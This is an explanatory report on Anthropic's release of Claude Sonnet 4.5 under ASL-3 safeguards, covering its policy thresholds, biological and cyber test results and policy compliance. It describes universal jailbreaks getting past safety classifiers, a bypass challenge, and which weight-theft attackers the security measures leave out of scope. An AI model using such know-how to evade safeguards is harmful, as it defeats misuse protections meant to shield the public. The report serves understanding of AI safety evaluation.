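# Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 protections

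## What is ASL-3, and when did Anthropic's policy call for it?

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, on 29 September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes the company's tests and its reasons for release, and lists the model's main strengths as writing software, carrying out long tasks with tools and operating a computer. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and called this a "precautionary, provisional action".

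The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public commitment from September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and was still in force when Sonnet 4.5 came out. Anthropic replaced it with a third version on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. The policy is voluntary. In May 2025, the TIME journalist Perrigo pointed out in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic itself judges whether it has complied, and that the only outside penalty for a breach is possible damage to its reputation.

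### Levels and thresholds

An ASL Standard is a set of safeguards for a model, not a rating of the model. It has two parts. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse by the model's users, and the Security Standard guards against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Under ASL-2, the baseline in 2025, Anthropic trained models to refuse harmful requests, enforced a usage policy, gave people a way to report vulnerabilities, and maintained security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 set stricter requirements for both deployment and security. ASL-4 was still mostly undefined. Anthropic had named the capabilities that would require it and promised to describe the safeguards later.

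A model moves up a level when it reaches a Capability Threshold, an ability that Anthropic specified in advance as too risky for the existing safeguards. Two of the thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

CBRN-3 is the ability "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for instance, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". It requires both halves of ASL-3. CBRN-4 is the ability "to substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for example through "novel weapons design", much faster development or a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. In practice, Anthropic interpreted CBRN-4 as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level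 PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

An appendix to the policy words the CBRN-3 threshold slightly differently. It refers to significant assistance in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons, where the main text has "and deploy", so help with a single stage might be enough. Under the appendix, Anthropic measures this assistance by comparing what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attacker has funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it treats as sensitive and does not publish.

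### What happens when the answer is unclear

Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, since that would mean watching novices try to build weapons. The decision therefore depends mostly on the rule for doubtful cases. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then applies the ASL-3 safeguards and runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

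Anthropic must therefore show that a model is safe enough before giving it weaker protections. A model must undergo a comprehensive assessment if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. Testers map out the most likely routes to harm and test for the skills those routes require. They use versions of the model without harmlessness training, because refusals could hide what it can do and a real attacker might jailbreak or steal the model. They also informally forecast how much the results could improve with further training and better prompting before the next round of testing. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If they decide to deploy the model, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults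 on the policy.

Anthropic may therefore release a model under ASL-3 either because it has found that the model can help novices towards a weapon or because it has failed to establish that the model can't. In a footnote to the rule, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic also reads the policy as allowing it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

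### The Deployment Standard

For ASL-3, Anthropic must show that its measures make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy has seven criteria, including layered defences, adversarial testing, prompt repair and monitoring, but no numerical pass mark. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the phrase to mean that the company must identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in those paths. Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings are possible, such as a duty to guard against every path, but rejected them as disproportionate to their benefits.

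After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across a whole subject. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an approach of making these jailbreaks hard to find, detecting them when someone does find one, and fixing the gap quickly.

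Real-time classifiers, which are separate language models, do the first job by reading the main model's inputs and outputs and blocking a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of forbidden requests, clearly harmless ones, and borderline ones that involve the same science. In May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes them as aimed at CBRN weapons more broadly. Because they sometimes flag innocent conversations, the company let users continue an interrupted conversation with the older Sonnet 4, which it considered a lower CBRN risk.

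The evidence that classifiers work is decent, though most of it concerns earlier versions. In a public challenge, 339 people got past a prototype on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four managed all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be weaker than these results suggest. Anthropic also ran a trial with 24 novices in three equal groups. The group with a safeguarded model and a working jailbreak wrote no better plans than the group with only the internet, while the group with an unguarded model did significantly better. The jailbreak seems to have made the model less useful as well as weakening its defences, but Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

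To detect jailbreaks, Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past traffic, pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. Repairs can often take 1 to 10 days, though deeper flaws may take weeks or months. One method is to have a language model write many variants of a newly found attack and retrain the classifier on them. In a test on past attack data, this cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%. The "robust" standard still allows for some failures, since Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak might be available for as much as one day in every five to ten.

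The ASL-3 deployment measures are not meant to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions, or requests for single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a known nerve agent. Anthropic also admitted that protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance or takes a route the company did not study. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Perrigo that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" uses, meaning those that could cause a pandemic, rather than block every biological weapon that might kill people.

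### The Security Standard

Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the classifiers, so the Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed more than 100 new controls. Many are ordinary good practice at security-conscious companies. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and company devices run only approved software.

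Limits on outbound data are less common. A large model's weights are a very big file, so restricting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them slows a thief down and makes the unusual traffic easier to spot. In May 2025 these limits were "preliminary". Anthropic hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken in would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

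The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. State programmes that target Anthropic specifically and around ten non-state groups with state-level resources are out of scope. Employees who hold, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights are also excluded, an exemption that Anthropic widened in version 2.2. Anthropic reasons that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to the harm state attackers can already do. Leaving states out would no longer be justified if a model could substantially help a state weapons programme, so the security case also depends on ruling out CBRN-4.

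### The first use, in May 2025

Anthropic had already applied these protections to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 alongside the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, an ASL-2 model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, the company used ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model passed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not determined that it did. It judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to need the stricter standard, and it ruled out ASL-4 for both models.

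Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 partly because of test results and partly because of an earlier decision. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. Anthropic explained that it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to learn from running them. It left open returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model fell short of the ASL-3 threshold.

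The most informative test was an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources; the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

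| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5× or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 came in under 2.8×, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to that threshold to clear the model. This was more cautious than the number strictly required, but sensible, because the number is uncertain. If the control group's score moves by its stated margin, to 12% or 38%, the uplift for Opus 4 ranges from under 2× to over 5×, which includes both thresholds. The upper threshold also suited the scale poorly, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×.

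The trial had other limits. Every participant made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written. Writing a plan is also a much weaker test than carrying one out, which takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill. However, 1.70× may be too low, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

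Other tests also separated the two models, though less clearly than their ASL levels suggest. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the acquisition process, but no significant increase from Sonnet 4. In two automated tests of long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and one above 80% as evidence that a model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the range where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 based on the evidence as a whole, even though these two scores did not rule out ASL-3.

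How far better plans lead to better laboratory work remains uncertain. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory tasks and Claude gave no visible advantage, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. A much larger trial points to a gap between computer work and laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 novices with language models completed a core laboratory workflow, against 5 of 76 with the internet alone. So few people finished in either group that the models could still have doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it. On computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The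 May 2025 trial also tested work at a computer rather than in a laboratory. It gave Anthropic good reason to doubt that Opus 4 was safely below CBRN-3, but much weaker reason to think that the model had crossed it.

For the next four months, Anthropic applied ASL-3 only to Opus models. On 5 September 2025, it wrote that it used the real-time classifiers only on the Opus 4 family, the models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to an attacker. Sonnet 4.5, released later that month, was the first model outside that family to get them.

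## Why did Anthropic choose ASL-3, and what did its tests show?

Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.5 by comparing it with two models that already had those protections, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 was an incremental update from August 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 kept the ASL-3 protections of Opus 4, and Anthropic checked it only with automated tests.

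Anthropic prepared to release Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 because of how capable it expected the model to be relative to Opus 4.1. It judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed, and that the policy therefore did not call for a comprehensive assessment. It then ran automated tests covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, and compared the results with those of the Opus models. Sonnet 4.5 did better on many tests and about equally well on most others. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 needed the same level of protection as the Opus models. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision.

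Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 has definitively passed" the ASL-3 threshold, but could not clearly rule this out. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that the model "requires" ASL-3 protections. The two statements are compatible under the policy's rule for doubtful cases. The launch announcement was less precise. It described ASL-3 as part of a framework that matches safeguards to capabilities, but did not mention that Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold.

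The comparison is a good argument for at least ASL-3. If Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 with Opus 4, it could hardly do so for a model that did as well or better on the relevant tasks. The argument depends on automated tests tracking the ability that worried Anthropic in May, when much of the evidence came from the uplift trial. The comparison also doesn't limit how far the new model might exceed Opus 4.1, so Anthropic needed separate evidence to rule out ASL-4.

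In October, Anthropic used the same method to justify weaker protections. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* compares that smaller model with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 protections in May 2025. Haiku 4.5 scored the same as Sonnet 4 or lower on most of the ASL-3 biology tests. Anthropic released it under ASL-2 too, although it beat Sonnet 4 on one long virology task by 76% to 60%.

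### The biological tests

All the weapons tests with published results concern biology. Most are rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a high score means only that the test can't rule out the ability. Anthropic tested the finished model and a version without harmlessness training, gave them search tools or specialist software in some tests, and generally reported the higher score.

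| Test | Level | Threshold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | ASL-3 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 89% | 85% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | ASL-3 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 88% | 67% |
| Multimodal virology | ASL-3 | Expert average of 22.1% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| DNA synthesis screening | ASL-3 | One workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
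| LAB-Bench subset | ASL-3 | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three | Similar scores |
| Creative biology | ASL-4 | No fixed threshold | 48% ± 8% | 48% ± 9% |
| Computational biology | ASL-4 | Average score below a lower bound | Clearly below on three of six tasks | Below on four of six tasks |

The long-form virology tasks test whether a model using tools can complete the design and planning work involved in acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research company Signature Science. Each task combines workflow design with laboratory protocols, and the model must get every subtask right to succeed. The scores are based on five attempts, so they show the model's best performance rather than its typical one.

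Sonnet 4.5's lead on the first task was small. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic called its strongest biology model at its release in November, scored only 84.5% on that task, so a difference of a few points probably means little. The lead on the second task was larger, though 67% likely understates Opus 4.1's ability, because Anthropic did not test a version without harmlessness training on that task. The previous best score on the second task was 75%, from Opus 4.

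Sonnet 4.5's score of 89% on the first task is above the 80% mark for ruling in ASL-3, so it does not help rule ASL-3 out. The model passed that mark on both tasks, whereas Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had each passed it on only one. Yet Anthropic did not conclude that Sonnet 4.5 had crossed CBRN-3. It treats these marks as reference points, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after weighing all the evidence.

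There were reasons not to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 had reached CBRN-3. It did not reach the thresholds for DNA synthesis screening or LAB-Bench, and Anthropic had not measured how much it helped novices. CBRN-3 concerns what people can achieve with a model's help, while the virology tasks measure what the model produces by itself. Anthropic had written in May that rule-in tests typically involve human uplift trials. However, under this approach, reaching the 80% mark has no fixed consequence, and Anthropic did not explain how it weighed the two high scores against the other evidence. The omission made little practical difference at this level because the safeguards would have been the same either way.

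SecureBio's multimodal virology test consists of multiple-choice questions that combine text and images. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct answer and no wrong ones. Sonnet 4.5 scored well above the expert average but slightly below both Opus models, which had scored 42.9% and 41.1%. Anthropic no longer uses this test to rule anything out, since all its recent models beat the experts. It reported scores of 36% for Sonnet 4 and 32% for Haiku 4.5 but released both under ASL-2, so beating experts at virology questions was not enough to move a model up to ASL-3.

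Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. In the DNA synthesis test, SecureBio checks whether a model can design fragments that would assemble into a pathogen and also pass this screening. Across ten pathogens, Sonnet 4.5 could do one or the other but never both. It did slightly better than earlier models, but did not reliably meet two of the five grading criteria. On one of these it scored 0.42 out of 1, below the 0.5 that the smaller Haiku 4.5 later scored. Anthropic also defines a point at which a model is "close" to the threshold, but did not say whether Sonnet 4.5 had reached it.

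LAB-Bench is a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic uses four parts of it, which cover reading scientific figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four. It had no search or bioinformatics tools for this test, so it may score higher when a user gives it those tools.

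Overall, Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as Opus 4.1 on the ASL-3 tests, and better on long tasks that require tools. That was enough for Anthropic's argument, which only required that ruling out the need for ASL-3 protections be no safer for Sonnet 4.5 than for the Opus models.

### How firmly did Anthropic rule out ASL-4?

Anthropic wrote in its summary of the release decision that Sonnet 4.5 "remained well below ASL-4 thresholds across all domains of concern". It had two automated biological weapons tests designed for ASL-4, and neither alone supports such a strong statement.

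SecureBio's creative biology test has questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. The test measures a proxy for the creative thinking that new weapons might require, without including dangerous information. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48%. Anthropic had no pass mark, so it counted a score similar to earlier models' scores as weak evidence against ASL-4. It also warned that such comparisons can hide gradual progress past an important threshold.

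Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, Opus 4 scored 45%, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 48%, and Opus 4.5 later scored 52%. Each model was on par with the one before it, but the total rise was 11 points. Most of these scores have margins of 8 to 10 points, so some of the rise may be noise, but comparing each model only with its recent predecessors would not reliably show whether it is.

Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 79% when counting the best of 30 answers to each question. It preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 was right. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to the virology tasks, where Anthropic reported results over five attempts. Using different scoring methods made the ASL-3 results more cautious than the ASL-4 results.

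The computational biology test mattered more. The AI company Faculty helped Anthropic build six tasks in which a model uses specialist software and large databases to analyse or design features of pathogens. Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each task. Anthropic explained in August that a model scoring below the lower bound clearly cannot do the task, while one scoring above the upper bound is succeeding at it. A score between the two suggests partial ability.

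Anthropic stated that the test would support ruling out ASL-4 if Sonnet 4.5's average score stayed below the lower bound. It found that the averages were clearly below that bound on Tasks 1, 5 and 6. On Tasks 3 and 4, some attempts scored above the lower bound, and Anthropic reported instead that the averages stayed below the upper bound. That condition is much easier to meet. It implies that the model did not usually succeed, whereas Anthropic's stated rule required evidence that the model clearly could not do the task.

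Anthropic does not state in its written results whether Task 2 fell below the rule-out bar. The figure caption lists three tasks below the bar, and the text identifies them as Tasks 1, 5 and 6, so Task 2 must be one of the three that were not. Anthropic's other reports are consistent with this reading. In May, Anthropic found that half of the attempts at Task 2 by Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored above the lower bound. In November, it wrote that Opus 4.5 had crossed the lower bound on the same three tasks as earlier models.

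The gap in the evidence on Task 2 therefore predated Sonnet 4.5, whose average on that task was similar to or lower than those of earlier models. On Task 3, however, results that had been clearly below the bar in May were no longer clearly below it. Anthropic grades Task 3 as pass or fail, which makes the results vary widely between attempts.

Data leakage can also inflate scores on these tasks, because a model may find the answer in published papers or remember it from training instead of doing the analysis being tested. Anthropic thinks this probably explains why some attempts at Task 5 scored above the threshold even though the average was lower than for the Opus models. Leakage overstates a model's ability to do new pathogen research, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But the company did not report how much leakage affected Tasks 2, 3 and 4, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount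 those results.

In May, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were "still substantially far away" from helping to speed up computational work on pathogens, but in September it described Sonnet 4.5 as "trending towards the ability" to do so. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published the day after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 but noted that several scores were starting to move into the range of its thresholds.

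Later evidence also suggests that the margin was narrower than "well below" implies. In November, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level experts planned a difficult virology procedure. Those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, just under the 2× mark that Anthropic had set beforehand as an important warning sign. Their plans still averaged 5.8 critical errors, whereas an average of 4.5 or fewer would have raised concern. An earlier version of the trial found a 1.82× uplift for Opus 4.

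Sonnet 4.5 was not in either trial. On the automated biology tests, Opus 4.5 generally did as well as or slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, so a trial of Sonnet 4.5 would probably have had a similar or somewhat lower result. That fits Anthropic's judgement that Sonnet 4.5 did not need ASL-4. But Anthropic admitted in November that its case for ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.5 was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had a limited understanding of state weapons programmes and of how its tests related to them. It had the same difficulty in September, when it described its work on this threat as preliminary.

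### What Anthropic did not test

Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Sonnet 4.5 and had no outside experts probe the model for dangerous biological knowledge. It had done both for Opus 4, which a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned for two days, looking for abilities relevant to ASL-4. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also left out 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte staff had written. This omission mattered less because Anthropic had already found the human grading unreliable.

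Because Opus 4.1 had also received only automated tests, the most recent published results from trials in which people used a Claude model to plan a biological attack were those for Opus 4 in May. Anthropic assumed that two rounds of automated comparison could substitute for new evidence from people. That assumption was safe when it led to stricter safeguards, but riskier as part of the case against ASL-4, because a missed ability would have left the model with too little protection. Anthropic resumed uplift trials and expert testing with Opus 4.5.

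There is even less evidence on other weapons. Anthropic ran no internal tests for chemical weapons, because it prioritized biology. In May, it said that analysis by the British and American government AI institutes informed its view of chemical risks, but in September it said only that it relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect secret information, it gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. As a result, almost all the published evidence concerns only one of the four kinds of weapon the threshold covers.

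### Cyberattacks and autonomous research

The RSP had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic tracked the risk. Sonnet 4.5 outperformed earlier Claude models on 23 private challenges that Anthropic developed with the security company Irregular, though it solved almost none of the hardest ones. In simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 computers, it failed to obtain any critical asset on five of the networks. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks, but that cyberattack abilities were improving quickly.

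For AI research, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 ruled this out, and none of the seven staff members surveyed thought it could do the job. It did exceed the cutoffs on some narrower tasks, such as speeding up a small language model's training code, where its average speedup was 5.5 times and the cutoff was 4. Anthropic also thought its models had arguably reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It had aimed to have ASL-3 security in place by then, so it had a reason to adopt the security half of the standard that did not depend on weapons.

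## Did the decision follow the policy?

Anthropic could skip a comprehensive assessment of Sonnet 4.5 only if the model was not "notably more capable" than the last model it had comprehensively assessed. Version 2.2 of the policy defines a model as notably more capable if it meets either of two conditions. The first is a gain on automated tests in risk-relevant areas that amounts to a fourfold increase in Effective Compute. The second is six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic uses calendar time for the second condition because it has no better way to measure the improvement.

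The last model to get a comprehensive assessment was probably Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not name it when explaining the Sonnet 4.5 decision, but it was the most recent model to have had an uplift trial and questioning by experts. Opus 4 was released on 22 May 2025, a little over four months before Sonnet 4.5. Testing comes before release, so the six-month period may have started earlier, but it would have had to start before the end of March to end by 29 September. If Opus 4.1 counts as the last assessed model, the gap was less than two months. The calendar trigger was not met in either case.

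Under the policy's original timetable, a new assessment would have been due in August 2025, because the interval between assessments was three months until October 2024. Anthropic lengthened the interval because the shorter one pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also disclosed at the time that it had once missed the three-month deadline by three days, one of four small departures it found in the policy's first year. The change came almost a year before Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic can't have made it to suit this release.

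### The missing Effective Compute figure

Outsiders can't check the other trigger, which is based on Effective Compute. A K-fold increase in Effective Compute means that a pretrained model improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with K times the compute. The measure includes gains from both more compute and better algorithms. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining on a weighted mix of data, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question. In its account of the release decision and its report on the RSP tests, Anthropic gave no Effective Compute figure for Sonnet 4.5, only the conclusion that the model fell below the threshold.

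To define a threshold for AI research, Anthropic's policy estimated that effective training compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, combining 4.2-fold growth from more computing, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after pretraining. At that pace, effective compute would have grown about 3.5-fold between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, just short of the trigger. Without the improvements after pretraining, which the definition of Effective Compute seems to exclude, it would have grown about 2.4-fold. This is a rough check, because a single model can differ greatly from an industry average and Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models. It does make Anthropic's conclusion plausible, though Sonnet 4.5 may not have been far below the trigger.

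The policy's threshold for "notably more capable" also helps explain how Sonnet 4.5 could beat Opus 4.1 on many tests without meeting it. A model can double or triple its Effective Compute, and score higher on every test, before it reaches that threshold. Gains from post-training may count only toward the policy's time-based trigger.

The trigger determines how much new study a model needs, not which safety level applies to it. A model that only equalled Opus 4 would not have required a new comprehensive assessment, but it would still have needed ASL-3 protections.

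Opus 4 is a better baseline than Sonnet 4 because the comparison is meant to show whether an earlier assessment still holds, and Opus 4 was the stronger of the two models that Anthropic had found did not need ASL-4. Sonnet 4.5 had a larger lead over Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had also assessed in May. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, Sonnet 4 scored 0.403, Opus 4.1 scored 0.507 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514.

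### The sentence Anthropic left out

In the system card, Anthropic quoted both triggers and then the rule that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below them. It replaced the policy sentence between the triggers and this rule with an ellipsis. The omitted sentence lets the Responsible Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment of such a model at their discretion.

The omission doesn't affect whether Anthropic complied, since the officer was free not to use this power. But it makes the policy look more rigid than it was, because someone who read only the system card would not learn that the officer overseeing the decision could have asked for a full study. Anthropic did not explain why the officer chose not to, though it wrote that its approach allowed a "timely and appropriately conservative determination". "Conservative" fairly describes the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3.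 It fits less well for ASL-4, where skipping the full study meant relying on less evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary.

### Did Anthropic have to rule out ASL-4 again?

Version 2.2 took effect about a week before Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model, and its procedure is written for models moving up from ASL-2. The policy doesn't specify how to treat a later model that is similar to one already at ASL-3 and falls below the trigger for a full study. Anthropic wrote that it had followed its "established protocols for precautionary ASL determinations", but version 2.2 has no separate procedure by that name. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the same level as the Opus models was the obvious way to handle this case. It is less clear whether Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4 again.

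There is a good textual case that it did not. The rule that no further testing is necessary has no exception for models at ASL-3. Under section 5 of the policy, Anthropic does the follow-up check for ASL-4 using the procedures of section 3, which begin with the preliminary assessment. Section 6.1 also allows Anthropic to keep training more capable models after an ASL-3 release, "conducting preliminary and comprehensive assessments as before".

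This reading also makes practical sense. A comprehensive assessment includes a forecast of how much results might improve before the next one, so the finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 was meant to leave some room for better models. The policy also compares each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements would eventually add up and set off one of the triggers. If every update required a comprehensive assessment, the triggers would serve no purpose for models at ASL-3. On this reading, the policy did not require Anthropic to run the automated ASL-4 tests.

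The opposite argument relies on the conditions for release. Under section 6.1, Anthropic may deploy a model that needs ASL-3 only if it has the safeguards in place and has "confirmed that the model is sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds. "The model" most naturally means the one Anthropic is about to release. Section 4.3 also permits deployment "provided we have also conducted a follow-up capability assessment". The rule about no further testing, by contrast, appears in a section whose stated purpose is to determine whether ASL-2 remains appropriate.

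The Security Standard gives this stricter reading more force, because Anthropic's reason for leaving out targeted attacks by states depends on that follow-up testing.

Even the stricter reading does not require an uplift trial. For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must run tests that strongly indicate that a model lacks the necessary skills, explain the results, and check that the results don't come from flaws in the tests. It should also use findings from outside partners when it has them. Automated tests could meet that standard, but the ones for Sonnet 4.5 probably did not meet it on their own. The model scored clearly below the bar on only three of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic did not treat the creative biology test as strong evidence.

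The tests look better when treated as a check on whether anything had changed since May. Anthropic had studied Opus 4 with people as well as automated tests and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. It then judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not notably more capable, and looked for signs of a jump in capability. If section 6.1 allows Anthropic to count the earlier study towards its confirmation, the decision satisfies both parts of the policy. This seems the most reasonable interpretation, but it depends heavily on the unpublished Effective Compute judgement. The Opus 4 findings would apply much more easily to a model with 1.5 times the Effective Compute than to one with just under four times.

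Under the policy, Anthropic settles such disputes itself. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. It had also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether the company followed the main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. It is therefore hard to call the Sonnet 4.5 decision a breach, and hard for an outsider to confirm that Anthropic had the evidence the policy required.

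### How Anthropic handled later models

In October 2025, Anthropic relied on automated tests to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2. It said that it ran tests to rule out ASL-3 because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, and that the results met its rule-out threshold. It described the model as "well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern". That description was too strong, because Haiku 4.5 scored far above the threshold for ruling out ASL-3 on one long virology task. The model's similarity to Sonnet 4 was a better argument, but it depends on Anthropic having assessed Sonnet 4 correctly.

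The Haiku 4.5 decision carried more risk than the choice of ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.5. If the automated tests understated Haiku 4.5's abilities, the model was released without the classifiers it needed, whereas overstating Sonnet 4.5's abilities would have led only to some unnecessary filtering for users.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six months and two days after Opus 4. By then the calendar trigger alone would have required a comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic went back to uplift trials and outside experts. The contrast with Sonnet 4.5 suggests that Anthropic used automated comparison to cover the months between full studies, which is sensible and fits the purpose of the triggers. But the trial result, just under Anthropic's warning mark, also shows how much a full study can add when models are approaching a threshold.

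Anthropic continued to use this method after Sonnet 4.5. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, it said the decision was similar to the one for Sonnet 4.5.

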